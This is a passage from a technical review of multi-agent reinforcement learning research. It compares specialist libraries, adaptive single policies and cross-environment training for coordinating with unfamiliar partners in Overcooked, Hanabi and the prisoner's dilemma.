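The team also tested opponents from a separately trained population. Early in an episode, the estimates moved towards the familiar policies that behaved most like the new opponent. The network had more trouble identifying the opponent in the few episodes that lasted longer. The uninformed policy did poorly against such opponents when its training included no random mixtures. It also did worse when it trained only on random mixtures, probably because it got too little practice against the strongest strategies.

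### Cooperation without labels

Fictitious Co-Play freezes its training partners, so they can't learn to exploit the new agent. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied the case where an agent's co-players are learning too. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so independent learners tend to end up defecting even when they play many rounds.

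Each episode had 100 rounds. In half of the episodes, a learner played another learner. In the rest, it played a simple opponent defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners received no label identifying the kind of opponent.

The team tried two kinds of learner, both with a small recurrent network. One learned from reward alone by an ordinary method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, learned to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move it simulated the next 15 rounds and shifted its choice towards the moves that did better in the simulation. It also trained beforehand on 200,000 games between simple opponents. The second learner has much in common with a general agent model combined with a planner, so only the first is a pure case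 of the third design.

Both kinds of learner ended up cooperating with each other. Against the simple opponents, they worked out their opponent's strategy during the game and moved towards the best response to it.

The team then made two separate changes to the training, and each led the learners to defect. In one version, the learners trained only with another learner, without the varied pool. In the other, they received the simple opponent's five numbers at the start, or a signal that they were facing another learner. Identifying the opponent in this way left both players worse off. A likely reason is that it lets one network hold separate policies, as a library does, so the network can adapt to the simple opponents and still defect against every learner.

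### How an adaptive agent can be steered

Weis and colleagues' explanation depends on extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionist rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, and keeps the larger share. With the payoffs above, an extortionist can cooperate 80 percent of the time after the other player cooperates and never after a defection. An opponent that always cooperates then averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points per round, while the extortionist gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. An opponent that always defects gets about 0. Any agent that adapts to earn as much as it can will therefore cooperate, and the extortionist will earn twice as much.

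To test this explanation, the team first trained a learner against only the simple opponents and confirmed that it adapted to each of them within an episode. They then froze its weights and trained a new learner against it. The new learner discovered extortion: it behaved in ways that made cooperation the frozen agent's better reply, which pushed that agent into cooperating on unfair terms. The reward-only version earned about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point that mutual cooperation yields, while the predictive version earned about 0.9.

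Finally, two extortionists trained against each other. In the example above, an extortionist does best against another by cooperating more, since it gains 0.6 points for each extra act of cooperation. In the experiment, each learner's pressure likewise made the other more cooperative, first within episodes and then through changes to the weights. Pairs of predictive learners reached stable cooperation. Pairs of reward-only learners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into defection, depending on the random seed.

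This also explains why the labels did harm. A learner that can't tell what kind of agent it is facing has to adapt to all of them, so other learners can influence it. Labels let it stop adapting to other learners, which removes their incentive to cooperate with it.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could lead larger AI systems to cooperate, since those systems adapt in context and train on varied behaviour. The evidence so far comes from small networks in a game with two actions. They also prove that the predictive learners have an equilibrium in which no small change to any learner's weights would improve its predictions, but they don't prove that the learners cooperate at that equilibrium.

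Adapting to other agents therefore has a drawback that counts of parameters or training games don't measure. The frozen learner did what its training rewarded, and each of its cooperative moves was a sensible reply to its opponent. It lost out because its opponent had many games to learn how it adapts, while its own weights couldn't change. Any adaptive policy with fixed weights has the same weakness when others can practise against it. A player that always defects can't be pressured in this way, but it also gives up the gains from cooperation.

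## Specialists against a single adaptive policy: direct comparisons

Two papers from 2026 compare these designs in Overcooked with partners the systems never trained with, and their results seem to conflict. Ni and colleagues found that a library of specialists with a selector did better than a single policy trained with the whole pool. Wang and colleagues found that a single network that takes its past games with a partner as input did better than a library. The experiments differed in how well the library covered the test partners and in what the single policy could keep in memory, which probably explains much of the conflict.

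### Specialists chosen by predicted intentions

Ni and colleagues trained ten pairs of cooks for each kitchen layout. Besides the usual reward, the cooks received small random bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up a plate, which gave the pairs different habits. The team then worked out how similar two pairs were from how well their members played together:

s(A, B) = (J(A, B) + J(B, A)) / (J(A, A) + J(B, B))

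J(A, B) is the score when the first cook comes from pair A and the second from pair B. If each pair delivers ten soups on its own and the mixed pairs deliver eight, the similarity between A and B is 0.8. A clustering algorithm chose the number of groups and grouped pairs whose cooks scored well when mixed. The team then trained one specialist for each group.

The selector uses recurrent networks to predict what the partner will next pick up, put down or deliver, and where, from 44 possibilities. Each group has its own network, and a global network learns from all the groups. During play, the selector measures how far each group's predictions are from the global network's, adds up the differences over the episode, and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. If the global network gives an 80 percent chance that the partner will fetch an onion next, a pot-filler network that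 gives 90 percent adds about 0.04 to its group's total, while a server network that gives 20 percent adds about 0.83.

The selector relies on the global network to recognize the partner from the history so far, so this library of specialists includes a general agent model. The selector never checks a group's predictions against what the partner does next.

The team tested the system with ten new cooks produced by the same procedure, each with different random bonuses. The specialists matched or beat the single policy in six of the seven layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. The specialists' average score was also higher in both settings. The error bars cover variation between test games but not between training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change with retraining.

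Removing either the clustering or the selection lowered the score, but other design choices mattered less. The system did about equally well with two to five groups, and only slightly worse when the networks predicted the partner's six basic moves instead of its intentions. Another selector, which used a Bayesian belief to choose among specialists, took the same action as the cook that had trained with the test partner more often than the original selector did, but it scored lower on average.

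In Counter Circuit, the team varied the training pool from 5 to 75 partners and tested both designs with 25 new partners. Both improved as the pool grew, but the specialists improved more. In the signalling game, the two did about equally well with a small pool, but the single policy fell behind as the pool grew.

### Was the single policy able to adapt?

Ni and colleagues attribute the gap to a training failure. As with passing every round in the signalling game, a static policy is easier to find than an adaptive one, and small changes to it may only lower the reward. Training can then get stuck at the static policy, a local optimum.

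This explanation assumes that the single policy could have adapted. Ni and colleagues describe their prediction networks as recurrent but don't say whether the single policy had memory. If it had none, it could not have learned to adapt, however long it was trained.

In the signalling game, a Bob without memory can learn the code of a single Alice in the training pool and score 16 points. With two Alices whose codes differ on every signal, each guess is right half the time, so guessing earns nothing on average, the same as passing. With many random codes, he does best to pass every round, as in the earlier calculation. A Bob without memory would therefore become static as the pool grew, even if training worked perfectly. The result in the signalling game is consistent with either a training failure or a lack of memory.

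Single policies with memory don't always become static. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained recurrent policies on a game in which two players try to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds. Most of the single policies matched a partner with a fixed habit within one to three rounds. When every action was worth the same, a policy trained by Fictitious Co-Play earned a normalized return of 95 out of 100 with these partners. This game is much easier than the signalling game because each player sees the partner's last three actions and only has to copy them.

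Sriraman and colleagues also show that an uneven training pool can make a single policy perform worse than it could. Like Ni and colleagues, they clustered partners by how well the partners played together, but used the clusters to train one policy. In a version of the matching game where some conventions were much more common than others in the pool, giving every cluster an equal share of the training raised the normalized return with new partners by up to 40 percent. Clustering can therefore help a single policy too, so it isn't in itself an argument for specialists.

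The two sides in Ni and colleagues' experiment also used very different amounts of compute. The table shows the figures for a layout with three groups of partners. It leaves out the time spent training the partners, about two hours on a graphics processor, because both sides need those partners.

| | Single policy | Specialists with selector |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1 | 7 |
| Steps of play used to train policies | 40 million | 120 million |
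| Average steps per training partner | 4 million | 12 million |
| Processor hours | 1 to 2 | About 4 to 9 |

The seven networks are three specialists and four predictors. On average, the specialists trained three times as much with each partner as the single policy did, which could explain part of their lead. This difference may also have grown as partners were added to the pool. If the single policy kept the same budget of 40 million steps, it had about 530,000 steps for each of 75 partners, while each extra cluster added another 40 million steps to the library's training.

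### A transformer trained on specialists' games

Wang and colleagues built the Coordination Transformer, or CooT, to learn from specialists without keeping them. They started with 36 partners and a best response to each of them. Many of the partners had hidden preferences, such as a penalty for picking up plates. The network receives the current situation and up to five past episodes with the same partner, and learns to predict what that partner's specialist would do. The training loss is

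−log p(a* | s, C)

where s is the current situation, C is the set of past episodes, and a* is the specialist's action. The team drew the situations independently of the past episodes, so the network couldn't succeed just by continuing the last sequence it had read. It had to use the episodes to work out what kind of partner it had. The training set contained 315,000 such examples for each Overcooked layout.

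At test time, CooT starts with no past episodes and plays 50 in a row with a new partner while its weights stay fixed. After each episode, it adds the recording to its context, and once the context holds five recordings, it drops the oldest.

The main comparison methods are Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) and Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), which each use reinforcement learning to train one recurrent policy with a varied pool of partners. Wang and colleagues added three ways of adapting to a new partner. The first keeps updating HSP's weights during the test. The second, HSP-meta, compresses earlier episodes into a short code and feeds it to the policy. The third, PACE, does the same but also learns to identify the training partner. Two imitation policies learn to copy the specialists' actions, one from only the current frame and the other with memory of the current episode.

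The table gives average reward per episode. Episodes lasted 200 steps, half the usual length, so the scores are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

| System | Ring | Ring with more recipes | Counter Circuit | Asymmetric Advantages | Bothway | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 129.5 | 101.9 | 68.8 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 29.4 | 21.4 | 134.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
| HSP with weight updates | 41.3 | 29.2 | 21.7 | 133.6 | 55.8 | 56.3 |
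| HSP-meta | 29.8 | 30.2 | 3.3 | 113.2 | 20.4 | 40.2 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 127.4 | 22.8 | 41.8 |
| PACE | 33.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 124.1 | 14.9 | 36.0 |
| Imitation, no memory | 26.2 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 108.8 | 99.0 | 50.8 |
| Imitation, memory within the episode | 28.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 105.5 | 93.6 | 52.9 |

CooT has the best average, but about three-quarters of its lead over HSP comes from Bothway, the layout where both cooks can reach the onions and pots but only one can reach the plates and serving station. Imitation without memory scored 99.0 there, almost as much as CooT, so CooT's advantage there seems to come from copying specialists rather than from reading past games.

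Past games appear to matter much more in the ring with tomatoes, where partners can prefer different recipes. CooT scored 46.0 there, compared with 9.0 for imitation without memory and 22.0 for imitation with memory of the current episode. The networks also differ in design, so the extra history may not explain the whole gap. In the ordinary ring and in Asymmetric Advantages, the scores of CooT and HSP were too close to rank, given the variation between training runs.

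HSP-meta and PACE had access to past episodes but still did worse than plain HSP on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compressed codes in these two methods lost details that matter for coordination and made training unstable. Updating HSP's weights during the test hardly changed its score, and in a separate test in the ring, larger updates made the score worse.

CooT still fell far short of a specialist, earning on average 57 percent of what a best response to the same partner would earn. HSP earned 44 percent. In a football task with two unfamiliar teammates, CooT scored 2.5 goals per episode, compared with 2.0 for imitation and 1.5 for HSP, although the ranges for CooT and imitation overlap.

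### How quickly CooT adapts

The scores in the table are averages over 50 episodes, which favours a system that carries information from one episode to the next. In the ring, CooT earned 29.6 in its first episode with a new partner and averaged 39.6 over the first five. HSP averaged 41.1 without using earlier episodes. In Counter Circuit, CooT earned 21.3 in its first episode, about the same as HSP's average. Any advantage CooT has in these two layouts is therefore few-shot, and isn't evidence of better zero-shot play.

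A separate comparison covered only the first episode, when CooT had no past games to use. GAMMA, which trains with generated partners, scored 29.8 in the ring and 9.6 in Counter Circuit. CooT matched it in one layout and beat it in the other.

Averaged over all layouts, CooT improved for about 15 episodes, and in the ring with more recipes it kept improving for all 50. Its context holds only the last five episodes, so the amount of evidence stops growing after the fifth. The later gains may come from better evidence, because CooT trained on recordings of specialists playing well, and its own games look more like those recordings as they improve.

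A longer context did not always help. In the ring, CooT scored 33.9 with one past episode, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues think the oldest episodes mislead it, because they show how the partner behaved before CooT had adjusted. Ni and colleagues' selector generally did better with a longer history, but that history covered only the current episode.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the partner partway through a test. They used three partners: one that disliked standing still, one that liked it, and one that avoided plates. CooT needed one to six episodes, 3.7 on average, to play as well with the new partner as it would have without the switch. The slowest recoveries took about as long as it took for the old partner's games to drop out of the five-episode context. Ni and colleagues' selector can change specialists at any step, but it adds up evidence from the whole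 episode. If a partner changed strategy late, the evidence for the new strategy would have to outweigh all the earlier evidence.

In a human study, 36 participants played eight rounds in the ring with each of four agents. CooT earned 63.5 points per round, MEP 53.0, memoryless imitation 51.0 and HSP 40.5. Half of the participants chose CooT as their favourite. Its adaptivity rating was also the highest, but only narrowly, at 3.1 against 2.9 for MEP, which can't remember earlier rounds. CooT received 13 negative comments, including one that it "refused to adapt to my strategy", and MEP received 11. HSP scored highest of the four agents with simulated partners in the same kitchen but lowest with people, so rankings from simulated partners may not carry over to humans.

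### Why the library failed in one test and not the other

Wang and colleagues tested PLASTIC in the ring. This earlier system identifies a familiar team and plays the policy stored for it. It scored 19.4, while CooT scored 38.3. Imitation without memory, which copies all the specialists at once instead of trying to choose the right one, scored 26.2.

The likely reason is that none of the stored specialists suited the new partners well, so even accurately identifying the nearest match would not have been enough. Training specialists scored low when paired with test partners. The test partners also behaved very differently from the training partners. In the same situations, their actions were on average slightly closer to a random player's than to the training partners'.

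Ni and colleagues gave their library an easier test. The random bonuses they used were typically between 0.15 and 0.5 points per event, while a delivered soup earned 20 points, so their cooks probably differed mostly in how they made soup. Some of Wang and colleagues' cooks, by contrast, lost 20 points for delivering a soup or for picking up an onion. A specialist for a cook with mild preferences can often play with a similar cook, but may be useless with one that avoids onions.

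CooT also depends on its training partners. With 12 of them instead of 36, its score in the ring fell by 24 percent, to 29.1, while the score of memoryless imitation fell by about 42 percent. CooT can combine what it learned from several specialists, whereas PLASTIC has to choose one specialist's policy and play it.

The two papers also differ in their training signal. The single policy in Ni and colleagues' experiment learned from reward, so it had to discover both the strategies and how to choose among them. CooT received the right answer for every example, so it didn't have to find good play by trial and error, and it avoided much of the problem that Ni and colleagues describe.

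CooT's advantage over specialists is smaller than a comparison of scores alone would indicate, because the 36 specialists must be trained first, even though the finished system no longer needs them. CooT then takes about 19 hours to train for one layout, compared with about 5 hours for HSP or MEP. Neither figure includes the time needed to create the original partners and specialists, though some of that earlier work is shared because HSP also needs a varied set of partners. HSP and MEP also had the advantage of extra rewards for intermediate steps during training. Without those rewards, HSP's average fell from 56.2 to 38.8.

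Another limit of imitation, as Ortega and colleagues explained, is that copying experts who already know the partner's type does not teach a network to try actions just to learn about its partner. Training on reward can teach this. Sriraman and colleagues used games in which some conventions earned more reward than others, and trained a policy with some partners that could follow only one convention and others that could follow several. The policy learned to use three to six rounds to test whether its partner could switch to a better convention.

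In the matching game, this policy earned a normalized return of 53 with adaptable partners, compared with 24 for Fictitious Co-Play. With partners that couldn't adapt, it earned about 37, almost the same as Fictitious Co-Play. Like the ordinary policies here, a selector that only identifies the partner's current habit would match the partner's first convention without finding out whether the partner could do better.

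### The comparison with equal budgets

No published experiment seems to have matched a library and a single adaptive policy on number of parameters or training data. The closest is the benchmark in *JaxAHT*, which compared three kinds of single policy using the same partners and the same number of training steps: LIAM and MeLIBA, which build explicit models of the partner, and an ordinary policy without one.

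The result depended on the task. In Overcooked, where the cooks have to take complementary roles, MeLIBA did much better than the other two methods. In a food-gathering game, all three did about equally well. In a small version of Hanabi, the ordinary policy was clearly best. The team suggests that a separate modelling objective can interfere with learning to earn reward when the policy would have learned the needed information anyway. The benchmark did not include a library with a selector.

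To estimate the best possible score with each test partner, the team trained a specialist policy with that partner alone. Unexpectedly, policies trained with a varied pool of partners sometimes scored higher, even though they had never trained with that partner. The team thinks some partners are hard to learn from alone, and that skills learned with other partners help. A specialist trained from scratch is therefore not always close to a true best response. Starting each specialist from a general policy might improve a library of specialists.

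A fair test would train every design on the same pool of partners for the same total number of steps, including the steps spent on specialists and on recordings for the selector. It would compare four systems: a library with a selector, a policy with memory trained on reward, the same policy trained to imitate the specialists, and a policy without memory. Each single policy should have as many parameters as the whole library, which in Ni and colleagues' three-group kitchen means all seven networks combined.

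Half of the test partners should come from the same family as the training pool and half from a different one, with separate scores for the first episode and for later ones. If the reward-trained policy with memory still became static as the pool grew, that would confirm the training failure. If it caught up with the specialists, their earlier lead probably came from extra practice, extra parameters or being compared with a policy without memory. The test would have to cover several training lengths, because 40 million steps may be plenty to learn to play with one group of cooks but far too few to learn to tell the groups apart.

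## Whether the learning carries over to new tasks and environments

Nearly every test so far changed the partner and kept the kitchen. That suits a library, because each stored best response has the kitchen built into it. A general model of agents should be worth more when the kitchen changes as well, since moving the onions doesn't make a partner any slower or more stubborn. A full test needs four conditions:

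| | Known environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Known partner | Has the agent learned the task at all? | Does its skill depend on the layout? |
| New partner | Does its skill depend on the partner's habits? | Can it cope with both changes at once? |

A household robot that moved to another family would face a new partner in a new environment from the first day.

### Self-play in many kitchens

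Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents by ordinary self-play but gave them a new environment in every episode, a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). The agents don't train with a pool of partners, so any ability to cooperate with unfamiliar partners has to come from the variety of environments.

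The first experiment used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must each stand on a different one of two green squares. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the agents get 3 points per step while they hold both squares. Agents trained by ordinary self-play do badly with partners they didn't train with, because the red agent learns to go up in one training run and down in another. Fictitious Co-Play did better with new partners on the original grid but failed when the squares moved.

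The CEC agents trained with randomly placed squares and starting positions, and never saw the original grid. With partners from other training runs, they scored 0.931 on it. A perfect pair would score 0.955, because reaching the squares takes three steps. On 100 new arrangements, the agents scored 0.966. A likely reason is that "red goes up" is useless when the squares can be anywhere, so the agents had to learn a rule that works in every arrangement, such as "take the square your partner isn't heading for".

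For Overcooked, the team wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, scatters the onions, plates, pots and serving points, and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, all of them solvable. The team excluded the five standard arrangements from CEC's training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

Averaged over those five layouts, CEC agents scored higher with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained on the layouts. The comparison methods included Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict its actions. In 100 other generated kitchens, agents trained with these two methods scored zero. An agent trained in one kitchen therefore needs retraining for every other, which is the N × T problem described earlier, with quadrillions of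 tasks.

CEC agents could score well together just because every training run happened to settle on the same habit, such as always walking clockwise, so the team also paired agents trained by different methods. If designers repeatedly switched to whichever method scored best in these mixed pairs, most would end up with CEC or a version of it with extra training on the test layout. That extra training raised scores on that layout but lowered them in the 100 new kitchens.

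In a harder test, eighty people played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, two layouts that the main competing methods had trained on and CEC had not. CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. Participants still rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, which can lower the score when the person is following a poor plan.

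Keeping out of the way is useful with any partner and doesn't require knowing who the partner is. Gessler and colleagues' retraining experiment is consistent with this, since much of the trouble with strangers there came from unfamiliar positions, and an agent that has cooked in millions of kitchens has seen many positions. However, the CEC agents failed to learn either game properly without memory, and that result doesn't show what they used the memory for.

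Varying the partners as well as the kitchens, by combining CEC with E3T so that half of the partner's behaviour was random, lowered the average score on the five standard layouts from 131 to 28. The team blames the extra noise and thinks the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got the combination to work with a different kind of partner. In their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), they first trained eight agents separately by self-play across many environments. They kept two for testing and formed the partner pool from the other six, including copies saved early, midway and late in training. They then trained a new recurrent network, the cooperator, with these frozen partners, again across many environments.

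The cooperator also had to predict what would happen next. Its memory network turns the history into a list of numbers z, and another network uses z and the cooperator's own action a to predict the next state s′. The extra loss is

−log p(s′ | z, a)

The next state depends partly on the partner's action, so z has to hold some information about the partner for the predictions to be accurate. LIAM, described earlier, instead reconstructs the partner's observations and actions.

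The team ran all four test conditions in a foraging game, where two agents on a grid with two goals earn reward only when both reach the same goal and stay there. Every method did well with known goal positions and a known partner. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goal positions were new. CEC handled new goal positions with a known partner, but lost reward with a new partner. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, CEC earned about half as much as CECP, the only method that handled both changes.

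This seems at odds with CEC's near-perfect scores in the game with the green squares. The two games probably differ in which conventions still work when the layout changes. In the foraging game, the agents have to agree on a goal, and "take the goal further to the left" works wherever the goals are. Suppose half of the training runs settle on that rule and half on "take the higher goal". With random positions, the two rules pick the same goal half the time, so agents from separate runs initially agree only three-quarters of the time on average. Each rule works perfectly in self-play, so moving the goals doesn't push agents to change rules.

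An experiment by Jha and colleagues fits this explanation. They added two pink squares to the green ones and rewarded the agents for covering either pair. A preference for pink works in every arrangement, and CEC's score with strangers fell to 0.404 on the fixed grid and 0.446 on new ones. Fictitious Co-Play scored 0.251 and 0.005. Varying the environment removes conventions that depend on a particular layout, but the agent still needs a way to handle conventions that work in every layout.

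Such conventions also appeared in the kitchens. Zhang and colleagues found that when their self-play cooks held an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise, even though all had trained across the same huge range of kitchens.

### The kitchen results and the study with people

CECP had not trained on the five standard Overcooked layouts either, whereas the single-layout methods had trained a separate agent on each one. These methods included ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, PACE and CoMeDi, the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. CECP's average score with strangers across the five layouts was still significantly higher than any of theirs, and higher than CEC's. CECP also did best with artificial players that imitate Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people. In 100 further generated kitchens,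 the single-layout methods failed and CECP again outscored CEC.

The study with people used Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each of 73 participants played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. CECP earned significantly more than Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and CEC. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

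These results show that an agent new to both the person and the kitchen can outscore several agents that had practised in that kitchen. They don't establish that CECP is better than the strongest method trained for a single kitchen, because the six agents did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study.

CECP's lead over CEC is harder to explain because the two differ in several ways: CECP trains with a pool of partners, uses the prediction loss, and takes far more training steps. At 3 billion steps per agent, its six partners and one cooperator take 21 billion steps, seven times as many as a single CEC agent. Removing the prediction loss clearly lowered CECP's score with strangers throughout training. The team did not add the same loss to CEC, so it is unclear how much of the lead the loss would have closed without a partner pool.

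The CECP pool offers partners who can play in any generated kitchen, so the cooperator meets different habits in different kitchens. Within a single kitchen, the partners are not unusually varied, so that kind of variety doesn't explain the result. The team measured how differently the members of each pool act in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identically. CECP's pool averaged 0.30 across the five layouts, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43.

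### What the cooperator's memory holds

The team tested whether the cooperator keeps track of its partner by training a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the partner's training stage (early, middle or late) from z. The probe's accuracy was above chance and rose as the episode went on. The same kind of probe showed no such improvement when applied to CEC's memory.

The team then applied the probe to games with people. Participants it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the classes matched experience only loosely. The cooperator also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores.

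A probe of z can pick up the state of the kitchen rather than a judgement about the partner. A kitchen with a skilled partner has more soup cooking, and the prediction loss rewards encoding this in z. The team's behavioural test controls for this better because it compares the cooperator's actions in the same state with partners at different stages. In all five layouts, the actions depended on the partner's stage more than expected by chance.

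In one example from Coordination Ring, the upper pot has two onions, the right-hand pot has one, and the cooperator is holding another. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the closer right-hand pot, presumably leaving the partner to finish the upper one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and add the third onion itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking. It has evidently learned something about its partner that affects which pot it should use.

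Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that z is rather coarse, capturing general skill but not the intentions behind particular actions. They also deliberately varied skill in the pool by saving partners at several stages. The experiments suggest that general competence, such as finding the pots and giving way in a corridor, accounts for much of the success with strangers, and that self-play across many kitchens can teach it. Working out how good the partner is, or which of several workable conventions it follows, helps further, most of all in games like foraging, where two strangers can both play well and still fail to coordinate.

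### Taking an estimate of one partner to the next task

CECP carries over a skill at assessing partners, but it has to assess each partner again in every episode. Tisnikar and colleagues' capability estimates carry over facts about a particular partner, such as that it cannot lift heavy objects.

After each task, the system keeps the candidate lists of the partner's capabilities whose simulated events are close enough to what happened. In these simulations, an attempt that needs a missing capability has no effect. The estimated probability that the partner has a capability is the fraction of lists kept from this and earlier tasks that include it.

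The first test was a tidying task in an apartment, with 20 capabilities and so about a million possible partners. Over five tasks with the same simulated partner, the estimates became almost entirely correct. At the start, the partner had to correct about 75 percent of the robot's actions because they clashed with the partner's own plan. This fell below 30 percent with a partner who could do nearly everything, and below 5 percent with one who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. Some of the remaining corrections were about the order of the jobs rather than who should do them.

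Capabilities were harder to estimate in Overcooked, where the team combined three layouts with three recipes to make nine tasks and let the system learn from five. With ten capabilities to estimate, the error after those five tasks was still between 0.18 and 0.20, apparently the proportion of capabilities that the system got wrong. Many different plans take about equally long, so a partner who leaves the chopping to the robot may be unable to chop or may just have chosen another job.

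People vary even more in how they go about a task. The team therefore made a second version that simulates several good plans for each candidate list and keeps the list if any of the plans resembles what the person did. On 225 recorded games from 15 people, its estimates were substantially better than the original's. The team could use the recordings to check the estimates, but not to find out whether people would have worked better with a robot that used those estimates.

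The method needs a simulator, a list of possible capabilities from the designer, a goal that both players know, and a partner who can overrule the robot when their plans clash. The system can then use an estimate from one task in any other task the simulator covers, without training a new policy.

### From two players to five

The card game Hanabi allows a different change of task, which is to vary the number of players. The rules are the same for two to five players, but the best strategy changes because a larger group shares the same eight hint tokens. Some knowledge should carry over. For example, each colour has only one card of rank 5, so a player who learns that a card is a 5 should never discard it, regardless of the number of players.

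Most Hanabi agents can't even try the change. They receive the game as a fixed string of bits and choose from a fixed list of moves, and both depend on the number of players. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, described the game in words instead. Their agent, R3D2, uses a small language model to turn the situation s and each legal move a into lists of numbers, f(s) and g(a), and combines the two to estimate how good the move is. In the simplest form of this design, the value is the product

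Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

An extra player only adds a few lines of text and a few more moves to score.

The team trained R3D2 by self-play, either on games with one number of players or on all four game sizes. To test transfer, they teamed agents trained for the number of players at the table with agents trained for a different number, and these mixed teams still played well. With the same training budget, an agent trained on all four game sizes was competitive in each with an agent that specialized in one, doing better in some settings and worse in others.

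In the two-player game, R3D2 also scored about as high with agents from other training runs as with itself, whereas Hu and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents had lost most of their points with unfamiliar partners. R3D2 was trained without varied partners or a special training objective. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute much of its success to describing the game in text, because two situations that differ only in colour have nearly identical descriptions. A version with text input but a fixed list of moves did better with unfamiliar partners than the original bit-string agent, but not as well as R3D2. The way an agent represents the task can therefore matter as much as the number of partners it trains with. In games with more players, however, R3D2 scored lower with unfamiliar partners than in self-play.

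### Rigid conventions and the choice of learning rule

If an agent's representation can make it less dependent on its training partner, its learning rule might too. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) studies Disco103, a rule that determines how a network's weights change in response to experience. Its designers found the rule by meta-learning on single-player video games. Luo and Li used it to train cooperating agents and compared it with MAPPO, a standard method designed by hand. Only the learning rule carries over, since each agent still trains from scratch on its own task.

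In Overcooked's Cramped Room, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their training partner but only 3.0 on average with ten unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with the unfamiliar partners. The MAPPO agents and their unfamiliar partners also got in each other's way more often, 28 percent of the time compared with 13 percent. Luo and Li attribute this to rigid conventions that form during self-play.

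The scores should be interpreted cautiously because neither method taught the agents to work with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO's score with such partners was 9.8 points lower after training than before, and the reported difference between the methods implies that Disco103's fell by about 3.4. If a soup earns the usual 20 points, even the MAPPO pairs averaged less than one soup per 400-step episode. Gessler and colleagues' agents did far better in the same room, and almost as well with each other as with themselves, so conventions hardly matter in that room once the agents can cook well.

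A more useful part of the study is a way to check what a rising team score means. Let J₀₀ be the score of two untrained agents, J₁₁ the score of the same two after training, J₁₀ the score of the trained learner with the untrained partner, and J₀₁ the reverse. The team's progress is then

J₁₁ − J₀₀ = (J₁₀ − J₀₀) + (J₀₁ − J₀₀) + (J₁₁ − J₁₀ − J₀₁ + J₀₀)

where the terms on the right are the learner's own gain, the partner's own gain, and whatever depends on the two having trained together. In a navigation task, a short period of training with Disco103 raised the team score by 1.07, but the learner's own gain was −0.12. A designer who watched only the team score would have thought that the learner was improving.

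Training the partner on separate games, so that it and the learner could not shape each other, also helped in a longer version of the navigation task, raising the share of tasks the learner completed with unfamiliar partners from 46 to 56 percent. But in a flocking task where agents shelter one another from the wind, separating the partner's experience made Disco103 learn much worse, and the harm grew with the strength of the sheltering effect. The study compares learning rules and doesn't test whether either kind of agent models its partner.

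### Many kitchens, one game

All these environments are arguably small variations of a single game. Both cross-environment papers formally define their tasks as having the same rules and reward and differing only in the starting state. Every generated kitchen uses one of the same five sets of walls, and the cooks always make soup. For CEC and CECP, only the placement of the equipment in the standard layouts was new, and the generator could still have produced nearly identical kitchens.

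The huge number of kitchens doesn't answer the objection, because a million layouts that differ only in the position of a plate would add little of the diversity that Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory requires. The zero scores of the single-layout methods show how narrow ordinary training is, so they are also weaker evidence than they look for the breadth of CEC or CECP.

Changes within one game can still require a different strategy. Moving a pot in a kitchen can force cooks who could have worked alone to pass things across a counter, and agents that learned only a sequence of movements can't adjust. Switching between two-player and five-player Hanabi changes the number of partners and the best strategy, not just the opening position. The case for reusable learning is therefore fairly strong within one set of rules.

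There is much less evidence about transfer between different games. None of these experiments trained an agent with partners in one game and tested whether it understood partners better in another. The design of the capability estimates comes closest to allowing this kind of transfer, since "cannot carry heavy objects" would mean the same in a warehouse as in an apartment. But this would work only if a designer had put that capability on the list and built a simulator for both places.

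## Whether a capable agent must learn a model of others

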